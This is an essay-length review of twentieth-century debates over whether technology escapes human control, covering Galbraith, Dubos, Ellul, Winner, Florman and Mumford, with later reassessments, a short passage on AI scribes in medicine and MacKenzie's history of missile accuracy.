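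Johnson (1967), in *Marxism for moderns*, credited Galbraith with understanding Marx's method of social analysis and applying it to the modern economy. Galbraith's remedy also resembles Marx's, since he expected large companies to create the critics who would curb their power, much as Marx expected capitalism to create the workers who would overthrow it.

The remedy is hard to reconcile with some of his other statements. He wrote that "the imperatives of technology and organization, not the images of ideology," determine the shape of economic society. In his last chapter he called the area of choice over economic systems "exceedingly small". People might decide whether to have modern industry at all, he thought, but after that much of what happens is inevitable. Bliss found the book "strangely at odds with itself", because in one half Galbraith ridicules reformers for thinking they have a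 choice and in the other he is a reformer himself.

Galbraith's technological determinism was limited, which removes part of the contradiction. He thought that modern technology brings large organisations, planning and a close tie with the state wherever people adopt it, but that it does not determine what the organisations are for. Engineers and planners who can build bombers can also build railways, and he hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union would end their weapons competition or move it to safer fields.

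The rest of the contradiction remains, because Galbraith also said that the planning system shapes people's beliefs about which goals are worth pursuing. He needed educated people to be an exception. Yet he expected a chemist who spends much of his time working for Du Pont to adopt Du Pont's goals, and he thought economics had largely adapted to the system's needs. A contributor to The New York Review of Books mocked his hopes by mentioning McGeorge Bundy, a Harvard dean who became a presidential adviser and had lately turned his attention from retaliatory bombing to public broadcasting. Galbraith could point out in later editions that universities had led the opposition to the Vietnam War. Both examples are fair, and they suggest that educated people do not act as a group.

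In the New Republic's *Government and the Corporations*, the reviewer denied that the state represents only the aims of the industrial system, and argued that the state had developed "drives and urges of its own" since the 1930s. If so, Galbraith's diagnosis is too gloomy and his remedy is more likely to succeed.

### What the economists tested

Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attacked the book in *The Public Interest* in autumn 1967. Galbraith summarised the review in his introduction to the 1985 edition. Solow held that large companies still pursued profit much as the textbooks described, and that rival advertisers such as the car-hire firms Hertz and Avis cancel each other out. He also called economists "determined little thinkers" who would sensibly ignore such a sweeping book. Galbraith answered that, by the same reasoning, cigarette and whiskey advertisements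 would have no effect on how much people smoke and drink. He added that work on small questions should not protect large errors. Their disagreement was not political, since Solow described himself as biased in Galbraith's favour in *The truth further refined* (1968).

Solow's point about advertising is more damaging than Galbraith allowed. If Avis can undo whatever Hertz achieves, neither company has the control over its sales that its planning is meant to secure. Galbraith thought it absurd that companies would spend tens of billions of dollars on advertising to no purpose. Bliss replied that a large advertising budget no more shows that advertising is useful to an industry than a large defence budget shows that a country is secure. Bliss also complained that detached evidence was hard to find and that Galbraith offered none.

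Galbraith cited a 1968 study that bears on whether managers sacrifice profit. R. Joseph Monsen, John Chiu and David Cooley compared large firms fully controlled by managers with large firms in which owners kept a substantial stake, using data from 1952 to 1963. The manager-controlled firms earned a substantially and consistently lower return on invested capital. Galbraith's theory predicts this result, but so does the simpler theory that managers are careless with other people's money.

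Bliss doubted that growth and profit conflict much, because a company needs high profits to pay for rapid growth. Galbraith replied that over any given period the prices and sales that bring the most growth differ from those that bring the most profit. Bliss also pointed out that Carnegie, Rockefeller and Henry Ford kept building their companies long after they could have wanted more income, which would mean that the drive for growth existed before the technostructure.

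Milton Friedman, a leading advocate of free markets, gave a lecture in Britain on 31 August 1976 that focused on the lack of evidence for Galbraith's claims. Friedman (1977), in *Friedman on Galbraith*, said he knew of no serious scholar who had confirmed Galbraith's picture of the world, even among those who shared Galbraith's politics. He drew on other economists, including Harold Demsetz, who had tested some of the claims statistically, and concluded that the claims failed when checked. He thought Galbraith still believed them because Galbraith was a paternalist who thought he knew better than other people how to run the world. Whether or not this is fair to Galbraith, it has no bearing on whether companies control their markets.

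Friedman's verdict was too sweeping. Even Scott Gordon of Indiana University, one of Galbraith's harshest critics, agreed that managers run the modern large corporation, largely free of stockholder control, and have motives of their own. Galbraith's account of who runs a company was well supported, but he had much less evidence for his claim that the company controls its customers.

### What happened to the large companies

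In his 1985 introduction Galbraith admitted that he had not foreseen the wave of corporate takeovers, the strength of Japanese competition or the complacency of old organisations. He mocked the heads of United States Steel, writing that nobody fully appreciated "the intellectual qualities of a billet of steel" without spending a day with them. He had also become less confident in the educational and scientific estate, which had been in opposition since Ronald Reagan became president. But he argued that because change was central to his theory, admitting changes he had not foreseen affirmed it. This is a bad argument because it counts every surprise as support for the theory, which leaves no way for evidence to count against it.

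The economist Joshua Gans reassessed Galbraith's book after fifty years in the online *Harvard Business Review* (HBR, 2017). He had meant to explain how wrong Galbraith was, but found the book better argued than he expected. He still thought its main prediction had failed. The ten most valuable American companies in 1967 included AT&T, General Motors, Sears and Kodak. By 2017 the list included Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, and only Exxon Mobil, the main successor to Standard Oil, had a clear claim to a place on both lists.

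Gans offered an explanation that Galbraith might once have suggested himself. Skidelsky (1996), in *Book Review*, recalls that Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that big business, big unions and big government kept one another in check. By 1967 he had dropped the idea and treated shareholders as too scattered to matter. But investors then organised. Investment funds such as BlackRock and Vanguard accumulated shares, private equity firms intervened in management, and companies broke up their bureaucracies by outsourcing the work. Foreign rivals and new technology added to the pressure.

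Gans thought that some of Galbraith's account still held. Google and Facebook earned nearly all their revenue from advertising, and he took businesses' willingness to keep paying for it as a reason to doubt Solow. Bliss had rejected the same inference from spending. Gans's stronger example was Wisconsin's agreement to subsidise a factory for the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, since Galbraith had said that companies with large investments would turn to the state.

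Galbraith's son James, also an economist, defended the book in a 2007 foreword, which The Nation republished for the book's 50th anniversary as *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*. He argued that the decline of particular firms does not prove that they never had power. In his view, Japanese companies belonged to their own planning system, and Reagan's government responded to them by negotiating limits on exports rather than through open competition. He blamed the industrial collapse of the early 1980s on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which raised interest rates to 20 per cent under Paul Volcker. He thought his father's mistake was to trust that no government would be crazy enough to do this.

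The argument about Japan is only half convincing. Japanese car-makers did plan, but to General Motors a rival's plan was the kind of outside event that its own planning should have controlled. In his argument about interest rates, James Galbraith conceded more than he acknowledged. If a central banker and a new president could do so much damage to the largest companies within a few years, people outside the technostructure still had a great deal of power over it.

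That power was limited, however. James Galbraith wrote that bankers could squeeze or wreck a company, but did not understand its technical work well enough to improve it. His father had wanted people to redirect the large companies towards beauty, leisure and a safer world, but high interest rates could not do that.

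## Dubos: human adaptation to a harmful environment

Galbraith's hope that educated people would press for beauty and a cleaner environment depends on their noticing when both are missing. René Dubos (1901–1982) thought people might stop noticing. He was a French-born microbiologist who spent most of his career at the Rockefeller Institute in New York. Hirsch and Moberg, in *René Jules Dubos*, credit him with the first antibiotics systematically cultivated from bacteria and produced commercially. Soon afterwards, in 1942, he predicted that bacteria would adapt to such drugs and become resistant.

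Early in his career, around 1930, Dubos found a soil microbe that could destroy the protective capsule of a pneumonia bacterium. The microbe made the enzyme that did this only when he gave it the capsule material as its sole carbohydrate. He concluded that a cell has abilities that appear only when its environment forces it to use them. In *So Human an Animal* (1968), he applied a similar idea to people, arguing that their total environment forms them as much as their genes do. The book won a Pulitzer Prize in 1969.

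It also contains the paradox that Winner quoted, that technology cannot escape human control in theory but follows "an essentially independent course" in practice. Both can be true if people are able to control technology but don't.

### Slow genes and fast surroundings

Dubos argued that human genes had not changed significantly in the past 10,000 years, and that an office worker therefore has much the same biological equipment as an Ice Age hunter. This is slightly too strong, since the gene variant that lets many adults digest milk spread during that time. But at twenty-five years per generation, 10,000 years is only 400 generations, and the Industrial Revolution began about ten generations ago. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026), adaptive traits typically take thousands of generations to evolve, while surroundings can change much faster, a problem it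 calls "adaptive lag."

People can also adjust within a lifetime, without genetic change, and this kind of adjustment worried Dubos. In *The Diseases of Civilization*, Dubos (1969) pointed out that the body's defences often do harm later. Scar tissue closes a wound and helps stop infection from spreading, but in the liver it results in cirrhosis, and in rheumatoid arthritis it can lock a joint. He thought many and perhaps most chronic diseases were delayed effects of responses that had been useful at first.

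Dubos's main example was air pollution. Northern Europeans had breathed smoke and chemical fumes since the start of the Industrial Revolution, and he said they accepted their surroundings "almost cheerfully". They went on working, but chronic lung disease became the region's greatest medical problem. He expected the same pattern with other pollutants. Societies would control pollution well enough to prevent obvious poisoning, and people would tolerate the rest because it did not interfere with their work or with trade, but illnesses would appear decades later.

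Adaptation therefore removes the discomfort that would have led people to correct the harm. Suppose a city builds a motorway beside a block of flats. For the first month the residents sleep badly and write to the council. A year later they sleep through the lorries and have stopped writing, so the council assumes the problem has gone away and plans a second motorway. If the exhaust has been damaging the residents' lungs all along, the council has lost its main reason to change course, although it still has the legal power to do so.

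This argument could easily become impossible to refute, because complaints about city life would count as evidence of harm, and a lack of complaints would count as evidence that people had adapted to the harm. But Dubos's claim was easier to test than Heidegger's, because he expected the damage to appear in medical records whether or not anyone felt it.

### Which limits had evidence behind them

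The best evidence concerned early life. During the 1960s Dubos and his colleagues showed in rodents that a mother's stress, poor nutrition and changes in gut microbes could have lasting effects on her offspring. *Transforming Life* treats these experiments as groundwork for current research on how early conditions affect later disease. Dubos also cited an experiment in which newborn mice received one injection of particles common in city air, and many developed liver tumours as adults. Injecting newborn mice is a poor model of children breathing city air, but the experiment shows that harm from early exposure can stay hidden until adulthood.

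He also had reasonable evidence about air pollution, though he admitted that the long gap between exposure and illness made the cause hard to prove. In 1969 he complained that researchers had paid very little attention to the asbestos that brake linings and building insulation released. In *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, Longman and Shaw (2025) review later research linking air, noise and light pollution to poorer immune, reproductive, cognitive and physical function. They still call the general idea a hypothesis and discuss experiments that could test it.

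Dubos was less sure that crowding was harmful than his reputation suggests. He noted that modern cities were generally less crowded than those of the past, and that people in crowded places like Hong Kong and Holland had good physical and mental health. He thought the harm came largely from sudden crowding, as when farm workers moved in large numbers to the factory towns, and that those workers had needed only a few decades to get used to it. In 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, discussing his earlier book *Man Adapting*, approved of his hesitation over whether crowding and competition did permanent psychological harm.

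Dubos went well beyond his evidence on monotony. Experimenters had found that healthy people deprived of stimuli rapidly suffered mental breakdowns, and he concluded from this that towns need variety. But even a dull suburb has neighbours, weather and television, so it is very different from a sensory deprivation experiment.

Dubos's weakest figures were about length of life. He claimed that modern adults lived no longer than adults had at the beginning of the century, relying on a colleague's unpublished study and on his own count of obituaries, which he called "amateurish". Among scientists and physicians who died after the age of 30 between 1850 and 1900, 23.5 per cent had died by 60. For recent deaths the figure was about 30 per cent among scientists and 36 per cent among physicians. This does not show that lives were getting shorter, because a profession that has grown quickly has many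 more members in their forties than in their eighties. A larger share of its deaths will therefore come early, even if every member can expect to live longer. Life expectancy in middle age has since risen in most rich countries.

Dubos's largest claim was that people who adapted to ugly and polluted surroundings would lose some of their humanity, including their empathy and altruism. Logan, Katzman and Balanzá-Martínez (2015), in *Natural environments, ancestral diets, and microbial ecology*, looked for later evidence. They cite experiments in which people with a lot to attend to were less likely to return a lost letter or help someone find a contact lens, and studies that associate heavy screen use with less empathy. They acknowledge that much of this background research does not validate Dubos's theory. The distraction in the experiments may well reduce helping only temporarily, which would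 not show that people had become less altruistic.

The historian Warwick Anderson, in *Dubos, René Jules*, calls *So Human an Animal* a "hyperbolic elaboration" of *Man Adapting* and says that Dubos often supplemented ecological analysis with value judgments. Dubos could hardly have avoided value judgments, because biologists usually count a species as well adapted if it multiplies and spreads. People in industrial cities were doing very well by that standard, so he needed a different one to say that anything was wrong.

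### "Trend Is Not Destiny"

Dubos wrote in 1969 that "technologic forces over which man has little control" gave all cities certain features in common. He was more hopeful in "Trend Is Not Destiny", a talk he gave at the California Institute of Technology in October 1970. *René Dubos, the Autochthonous Flora, and the Discovery of the Microbiome* says that reviewers had found *So Human an Animal* gloomy and that Dubos, unhappy with so much negativity, began to call himself a "despairing optimist".

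In the talk, Dubos said that people who ask where technology is taking them should ask where they want it to take them. He had grown up in French villages where the land was still fertile after about 4,000 years of farming, while other civilisations had worn out their soil. He concluded that people could improve a landscape or ruin it, and he blamed the damage of his own time on "undisciplined technological growth". Dubos thought growth had become an end in itself, as Galbraith said it had for large companies, but only because people had surrendered to it.

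He found an example of this surrender in the guidebook to the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, which summed up progress as "Science finds", "Industry applies" and "Man conforms". Dubos called this a shocking social philosophy because he thought industry should make surroundings that suit people, rather than require people to adapt to the ones it had made. The guidebook is weak evidence of what the public believed, but it clearly states the view he opposed.

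Dubos argued that consumption was a more immediate threat than population. He said that American electricity use and waste were growing by 6 to 8 per cent a year and would therefore double "in less than ten years". That is true only if growth is above roughly 7.2 per cent; at 6 per cent, doubling takes about twelve years. The error does little to weaken his argument, because the American population was growing by about 1 per cent a year and would take seventy years to double at that rate.

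Projecting the trend forward is a bigger problem. If electricity use had doubled every ten years, Americans would have used thirty-two times as much in 2020 as in 1970, but actual use was far lower. Dubos himself told the same audience that direct extrapolations from the present were unlikely to come true.

Dubos supported his optimism with examples from history. Christians and barbarians had upset the Roman Empire, Renaissance architects had rejected the Gothic cathedral, and a few Bohemians in Paris had destroyed the academic art of the nineteenth century. These cases show that empires and fashions end, but none of them involved giving up a useful technology. Governments did redirect industry in his more recent examples, the two world wars and the space race, but they did so to build more machines, whereas Dubos wanted industrial societies to stop expanding without limit.

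Dubos proposed a "dynamic steady state", in which people would recycle materials and life could keep improving without endless growth in quantity. He was vague about who would bring this about, mentioning changes in lifestyle, a few strong personalities and "perhaps acts of collective sabotage".

The talk is also hard to reconcile with his theory of adaptation. Dubos took comfort from a general awareness of the defects in modern life, and said that even the village fool knew where present trends led. If people adapt so well that they stop noticing harm, it is unclear how this awareness became so widespread.

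Measurement can partly make up for the loss of discomfort by revealing harms that people have stopped noticing. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg made this point in *Human Values in a Technological Society* (1971), a symposium with Will Herberg and Harold Green, where he wrote that science had discovered the environmental crisis that technology had produced. It took scientific expertise to trace the smog over Los Angeles to unburned fuel in car exhausts, because someone looking at it would naturally have blamed factories. People who no longer mind the smog can still read the results and vote for cleaner engines. But this only works for harms that somebody has thought to measure, and Dubos complained in 1969 that nobody had systematically studied the biological effects of the various air and water pollutants.

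### Florman's defence of engineering

Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer, grew tired of hearing his profession blamed for the world's troubles. In his *Harper's* essay *In praise of technology* (1975), he argued against Dubos, Ellul, the historian Lewis Mumford and the social critics Charles Reich and Theodore Roszak. In his book *The Existential Pleasures of Engineering* (1976), he called *So Human an Animal* "an important feature of the antitechnology crusade".

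According to *Samuel Florman, In Praise of Technology*, a set of teaching notes on his argument, Florman replied that technology is something people choose to do, sometimes foolishly, and not an independent force. If some people force it on others, he argued, those who force it are to blame. Kirkus Reviews reported his complaint that talking about technology let the critics make the broadest accusations with the fewest specifics.

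Most of Florman's criticism does not apply to Dubos, who agreed that people had made the choices and could make different ones. Dubos lived in a New York apartment, admired landscapes that farmers had created, and did not think technology was harmful in itself. The second part of *Natural environments, ancestral diets, and microbial ecology* adds that he rejected any romantic "return to nature". In 1995 a reviewer in the Los Angeles Times seemed surprised that Florman had attacked "even" Dubos. Florman's mistake is partly understandable, because Dubos's warnings of a "technological take-over" and of technology's "destructive demon" could make him sound opposed to machines.

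Florman's other reply is much stronger. He saw no evidence that people need frequent contact with nature. Millions had spent their whole lives in cities, and he saw no reason to think those lives inferior. He argued that people were free to stay on farms but moved to town because they grew tired of the loneliness and hard labour. Dubos had pointed out that newcomers from the countryside had constantly renewed city populations until recently, so nobody yet knew how several unbroken generations of city life would affect people. This uncertainty is a reason to keep watching for harm, though it doesn't show that city life is harmful.

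Florman treated people's choices as good evidence of what suits them, but Dubos's theory of adaptation gives a reason to doubt this. A man can be happy in a flat beside a busy road even if the traffic is damaging his lungs. If a doctor finds such damage, Dubos is right whatever the man prefers. But Dubos also complained that city people had got used to "tasteless bread" and "joyless celebrations". No doctor can test for those, and if the man says he enjoys the bread and the parties, Florman was right to believe him.

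## Ellul and Winner: how technology could govern itself

Florman's main reply to the critics was that people choose to pursue technology. Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), one of the critics he attacked, thought they had little choice. Ellul was a sociologist and Protestant lay theologian who taught at Bordeaux. His main book on the subject came out in French in 1954. According to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis, its translator, John Wilkinson, heard of it from the novelist Aldous Huxley, who thought it would become one of the century's best works of social criticism. The American publisher, Alfred Knopf, could not read Ellul's difficult French and began calling the project "Knopf's folly".

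Winner got the idea of autonomous technology mainly from Ellul, but he rejected much of Ellul's reasoning and reworked the claim so that it doesn't depend on machines wanting anything.

### The one best way

Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, used "technique" to mean all the methods, not only machinery, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that are the most efficient available at the time, in any field. An economic plan is a technique, although it is purely intellectual work, and so are surgery, propaganda and a way of chewing based on the science of nutrition. He objected to economists who defined technical progress as growth in output, because their definition left out weapons, and he thought nothing in civilian life was as perfect as a war machine.

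Ellul used surgery as an example of how people come to adopt a method. In a passage reprinted in No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010), he wrote that an operation that was once impossible and can now be performed is "not an object of choice". He called this automatism. Once people have compared the methods and found the most efficient, he thought, they have nothing left to decide. Ellul, as Winner quotes him, called a person who appears to choose a better method over a good one "a device for recording effects and results" and said that a machine could do the same job.

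Heart transplants, which came after Ellul's book, illustrate the rest of his argument. In December 1967 the surgeon Christiaan Barnard gave Louis Washkansky another person's heart in Cape Town, and surgeons around the world performed about a hundred more transplants in 1968. Hardly any country had debated whether to have them. The operation had become possible and patients were dying without it, so a surgeon who could do it but refused would have had to explain why.

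Louis Washkansky, the first person to receive a human heart transplant, died of pneumonia after eighteen days. The drugs that kept his body from rejecting the heart had also weakened his defences against infection. Doctors therefore needed better drugs, tests to catch rejection early, and treatments for the kidney damage that the new drugs caused. Ellul called this kind of growth self-augmentation, in which each method makes others possible and leaves problems that people try to solve with more methods. He dismissed the hope that better organisation would cure the problems of machinery, comparing such a cure to "digging a new hole to fill up an old one".

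Ellul also thought that techniques multiply faster and faster, because a discovery in one field is useful in several others. The internal combustion engine, for example, led to both the car and the submarine. In his view, individual genius hardly matters, since almost anyone with up-to-date training can find the next step once the earlier ones are in place.

Techniques spread across fields because they depend on one another. A transplant programme needs a system for matching donors with patients, aircraft that can deliver a heart within hours, and campaigns to persuade people to become donors. It also needed a change in the law, because surgeons wanted hearts that were still beating. Partly for this reason, a committee at Harvard proposed a definition of death based on the brain in 1968. Ellul expected the state to eventually coordinate all such activity, because only the state could plan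 for a whole nation.

This is what Ellul meant when he wrote that technique had become autonomous. People still run every part of it, but they judge techniques only by technical standards. In a line that Winner quotes, Ellul wrote that technique "tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation". For example, officials who wonder whether their country performs too many transplants will look up survival rates, costs and waiting times. They may well find a better way to run the programme, but they are unlikely to conclude that people should accept death from heart failure.

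Ellul was a technological determinist about both the development of technology and its effect on society, but only for modern times. He thought that the ancient Greeks had deliberately held technique back for the sake of moderation, and that medieval Christians had asked whether each new method was righteous. These restraints ended in the eighteenth century, when populations were growing, the economy could absorb new inventions, and the guilds and communes that might have resisted were breaking up. Winner doubted that high ideals had ever done much to stop technique. He gave a much more ordinary example of successful resistance, in which the council of Nuremberg destroyed Hans Spaichl's lathe in 1578 because he had arranged to sell it to a goldsmith.

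### Thirty-one years without a transplant

The history of heart transplants in Japan is a problem for Ellul's account of automatism. A Japanese surgeon transplanted a heart in August 1968, the patient died, and prosecutors investigated the surgeon. The public distrusted the operation, and many people did not accept that a patient whose brain had stopped working was dead. No surgeon in Japan transplanted another heart until 1999. Most Western hospitals also stopped transplanting hearts in the early 1970s because too many patients died, but they started again when the drugs improved, as Ellul could have predicted. Japan held back for much longer, and for reasons that had little to do with efficiency.

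Ellul had a reply to such cases. Winner points out that Ellul never denied that people can block or redirect a particular technique. He thought that their decisions make no difference to techniques as a whole, which he treated as a reality of its own, much as the sociologist Émile Durkheim had treated society. Japan, for example, became a world leader in cars, electronics and industrial robots during the years when it had no heart transplants. The reply is consistent, but if no single refusal counts as evidence against Ellul's view, it is hard to see what would.

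Winner also faulted Ellul for treating science and technique as the same thing, for describing discovery as a steady accumulation when historians had found a lot of conflict and changes of direction, and for failing to distinguish inventing something from putting it to use. Winner nevertheless considered most of these complaints small, and thought that critics raised them to avoid Ellul's conclusions. He was too generous to Ellul about the last one, because the Japanese public rejected the use of a method that had already been invented.

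### Snowmobiles in Lapland

Winner criticised writers who describe machines as an evolving species. He argued that they leave human decisions out of their categories at the start and then announce that humans no longer matter. His own explanation combines a real process of change with people's readiness to let it continue.

Winner described a process he called technological drift. People introduce many inventions for narrow reasons, the inventions affect one another, and the results add up to something nobody planned. His most detailed example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps (now usually called the Skolt Sámi), reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and the herders soon saw that it would make their work faster. With snowmobiles they could do the annual roundup in one go, so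 they stopped spending the winter close to their animals.

The tame reindeer went wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly because snowmobiles had chased the pregnant females. Families needed cash for the machines and fuel, many had to sell their animals, and some herders became wage labourers. A very equal society became unequal almost overnight, and the Skolts had chosen none of these changes when they adopted the snowmobile.

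Pelto did not think that the machine explained everything. He also stressed that some individuals adapted much better than others. The case is still a convincing example of drift, because the effects arrived before anyone could organise against them. Winner thought this was a general weakness of democratic politics, which relies on people to recognise and defend their interests, when those whom a new technology is about to harm often don't know it yet.

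He added that the harm is rarely a complete accident. Industrial societies count on inventions to do more than their makers intended, and call the result progress. They usually make no plans to prevent the bad effects, even ones as easy to foresee as noise in cities.

### Power stations and exams

The technological imperative, which Galbraith had applied to large companies, differs from drift in that people can often foresee it. One of Winner's examples is electricity. People who cook, work and keep warm with it also need power stations, cables and fuel, so anyone who objects to the next power station seems to be attacking life's necessities. He borrowed another example from the historian David Landes. Textile machinery created demand for coal and steam engines. The engines needed iron, which needed more coal, and all of these goods needed railways and steamships, which used still more iron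 and coal. Winner also remarked that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them.

An imperative of this kind is always conditional. A country that wants electric heating needs a supply of electricity, but if it insulates its houses, it can build fewer power stations. The pressure is strongest when people forget they have other ways to get what they want.

Winner calls this forgetting reverse adaptation. His example is the College Board, which sets entrance tests for American universities. Computers scored its multiple-choice tests, so these could measure only what students could show by filling in squares. Many students spent much of their last school year practising for them. Their writing seemed to be getting worse, and an official at the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing unless the tests required it. The schools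 had narrowed their original aim of educating people to fit what the machine could score.

The process can also work in reverse. The College Board added an essay to the SAT in 2005 but dropped it in 2021.

Winner thought that large organisations reverse ends and means more deliberately. Besides managing their markets and customers, as Galbraith had described, they influence the officials who regulate them and announce crises that only they can solve. American power companies, for instance, spent millions advertising electrical appliances while warning of an energy shortage. After putting men on the moon, NASA looked for new projects that would keep its staff and equipment together. But this influence has limits. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in the mid-1970s, because politicians no longer wanted to pay for so much space travel.

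Ellul expected power to end up with a highly centralised state. Winner disagreed, because organisations strong enough to change their own goals would also be strong enough to resist a central planner. The system he described would be less tyrannical than Ellul's but no easier to control.

### The Kaiser's trains

Winner's last mechanism is loss of agency, in which people officially in charge cannot use their power because they do not understand the system they command. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. The army's plan for a war on two fronts began with an attack in the west. Just one of its forty corps needed 6,010 railway wagons in 140 trains, and the timetable fixed how many axles would cross a given bridge and when. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to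 send the whole army east. Moltke answered that "it cannot be done", because the arrangements had taken a year.

The story comes from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who also found evidence that the army could have changed the plan. Winner mentions this but thinks it makes little difference, since the Kaiser believed that he could not stop what he had started. But if Tuchman's evidence is right, it changes the lesson a great deal, because the Kaiser gave way to a general whose claim he could not check, and not to the railways. The president of Galbraith's toaster company gives way to his engineers in much the same way.

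Winner's example from Vietnam is stronger. In 1966 analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that American bombing of North Vietnam had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war in the south. Military intelligence had carefully counted the bridges and railway lines bombers destroyed. But it had treated the bombing and the war in the south as separate operations, so nobody systematically checked whether one affected the other. The analysts then recommended an elaborate barrier of weapons and electronic sensors, which Winner regarded as more of the same.

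### "But only of other men"

In reply to Melman's objection that people are captives only of other people, Winner admitted that his approach was one-sided, but said that the usual ways of discussing politics miss some important questions. He gave a better answer later, when he discussed responsibility. In the late 1960s a presidential panel examined the Department of Defense and often could not find out where important decisions had been made or who deserved the praise or blame.

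He also discusses William Calley, the American lieutenant tried for the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley's defence called him a mere cipher in the army's vast mechanism, while his superiors said they did not know what was happening in the field. Winner accepts neither excuse. He argues that a large organisation provides such excuses to everyone in it.

This answers part of Melman's objection, because citizens cannot watch the people who decide if even an official inquiry cannot identify them. But Winner also describes officials who arrange in advance not to receive damaging information, so that they can later say truthfully that they did not know. These officials are still in control and are using the system's complexity to protect themselves. Melman was right to worry that a theory of runaway technology would help them.

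The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own and make people their servants. He called fear and hatred of the machine "amongst the stalest and most pervasive emotions of modern life". Ellul sometimes wrote as if technique did have a spirit, and Kateb's criticism fits those passages. It does not apply to drift or reverse adaptation, which need only the will of people such as the Skolts and the schoolteachers. The age of a fear also does not show that it is mistaken. Winner conceded that such ideas had sometimes accompanied hostility to modern life and even fascism.

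The most damaging complaint is that Ellul's idea of technique covers too much. Winner defended the definition by arguing that English speakers now use "technology" just as broadly, for machines, methods and organisations. This defence is weak, because Winner himself had complained that a word which means everything "threatens to mean nothing", and a word in common use may still be too broad to be useful for testing a theory.

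Winner's four mechanisms are a better response, because each can be checked in a particular case. He proposed testing reverse adaptation by working out how much of the American federal budget went to goals that people had freely chosen and how much to the needs of existing systems, but he did not carry out the test. His examples show that all four mechanisms occur, but he chose them because they fit, so they cannot show how common such cases are. Historians have since studied particular technologies closely enough to give a better idea.

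### Technology as legislation

Winner concluded that technologies work like laws. A network of motorways settles for decades where people can live and how they get to work, yet people seldom debate it as they would a constitution. He compared modern citizens to American founders who had slept through the convention of 1787. He wanted technologies to be designed so that non-experts can understand them, they are easy to change and they create as little dependence as possible.

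Winner did not think technology was evil. In his reading of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the inventor is at fault for running away from his creature on the night it comes to life and making no arrangements for it. The creature later asks, reasonably, for a place among human beings, and turns violent only after people have rejected it.

Winner called his most unusual proposal "epistemological Luddism", after the textile workers who broke machines in early nineteenth-century England. A group would agree to live without cars, television or telephones for a while, without destroying them, and carefully note what they missed. They could then decide whether to start using them again. He also suggested leaving some failing systems unrepaired, to see what people would put in their place.

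This would work well for television but would be much harder with electricity or the water supply, because Winner ruled out anything that would put lives at risk. People also depend most on the systems they cannot safely switch off.

### Mumford's megamachine and its heirs

Lewis Mumford, the American historian whom Florman also attacked, traced the problem back to ancient Egypt. He contrasted small-scale tools and crafts with huge, centrally directed systems, which he called megamachines. The first, in his view, was the army of labourers who built the pyramids, so a megamachine could consist almost entirely of people. Mumford blamed greed, pride and the hunger for power. He also rejected the belief that humans are essentially toolmakers, arguing from evidence of early ritual and symbols that they had developed their minds first.

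Mumford's theory is easier to reconcile with Melman's objection than Ellul's is, because a megamachine has a ruler, such as a pharaoh, in charge of it. Winner was not persuaded by Mumford's remedy, a return to the older tradition of craftsmanship, because the way of life that had supported that tradition was gone.

The English novelist and essayist Paul Kingsnorth draws on Mumford and Ellul in *Against the Machine* (2025). He uses "the Machine" to mean a whole civilisation, including its markets, governments, digital networks and outlook, and argues that it cuts people off from place, community and religious faith. His concept is even broader than Ellul's technique, so it is at least as hard to test.

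Another 2025 paper, on AI scribes, applied this tradition to medicine, where its claims are easier to check. An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors want it because they spend so much time typing, partly because hospitals adopted computerised records, so Ellul could have called it another technology introduced to fix a problem created by an earlier one. If he was right, clinics will respond to easier notes by asking for longer ones, and doctors will need a further program to summarise them. A hospital could test this by comparing the length of its notes before and after it introduces the scribe. It could also follow Winner's advice by switching the scribe off for a month and asking the doctors what they missed about it.

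## Missile guidance and machine tools: two historical tests

Winner picked examples that fitted his theory. A fairer test is to take a technology that seems to have advanced by itself and check whether anyone was pushing for its development. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie did this for the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, and the historian David Noble did it for automatic machine tools.

### Who wanted accurate missiles

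The first American intercontinental missiles, in the late 1950s, were likely to miss their targets by a mile or more. By the late 1980s the best ones missed by about a hundred metres. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie (1990) drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials, including McNamara, to explain the change. He argued that engineers, laboratories, companies and rival armed services had worked to win support for greater accuracy. He rejected the ideas that accuracy improved naturally and that governments simply asked for better weapons and got them.

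A missile with inertial guidance navigates without outside signals. Gyroscopes track direction, accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer adds up the changes to calculate the missile's position. In the 1940s the physicist George Gamow doubted that this could work over long distances, because an accelerometer cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent years persuading the Air Force to pay for it anyway. In 1953 his equipment guided a bomber from Massachusetts to Los Angeles. Operators on the ground could instead steer a missile by radio, as they did with the early Atlas missiles, but an enemy could jam the signal or bomb the ground station.

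The value of accuracy depends on the target. A large warhead that lands a mile from the centre of a city still destroys most of it, but a missile silo under thick concrete is much harder to destroy. By a common rule of thumb, a warhead's effectiveness against such a silo rises with the two-thirds power of its explosive yield and falls with the square of its miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore improves effectiveness as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

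The Air Force wanted accurate missiles so that it could destroy Soviet missiles before launch. The Navy needed accuracy less, because its Polaris submarines, on patrol from 1960, could survive a surprise attack and retaliate against cities. The programme's managers cared more about finishing on time than about hitting silos. The Navy developed a missile accurate enough to hit silos, Trident II, only in the 1980s, after defence officials had pressed for one for years. MacKenzie concluded that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ever accepted deterrence as the public understood it.

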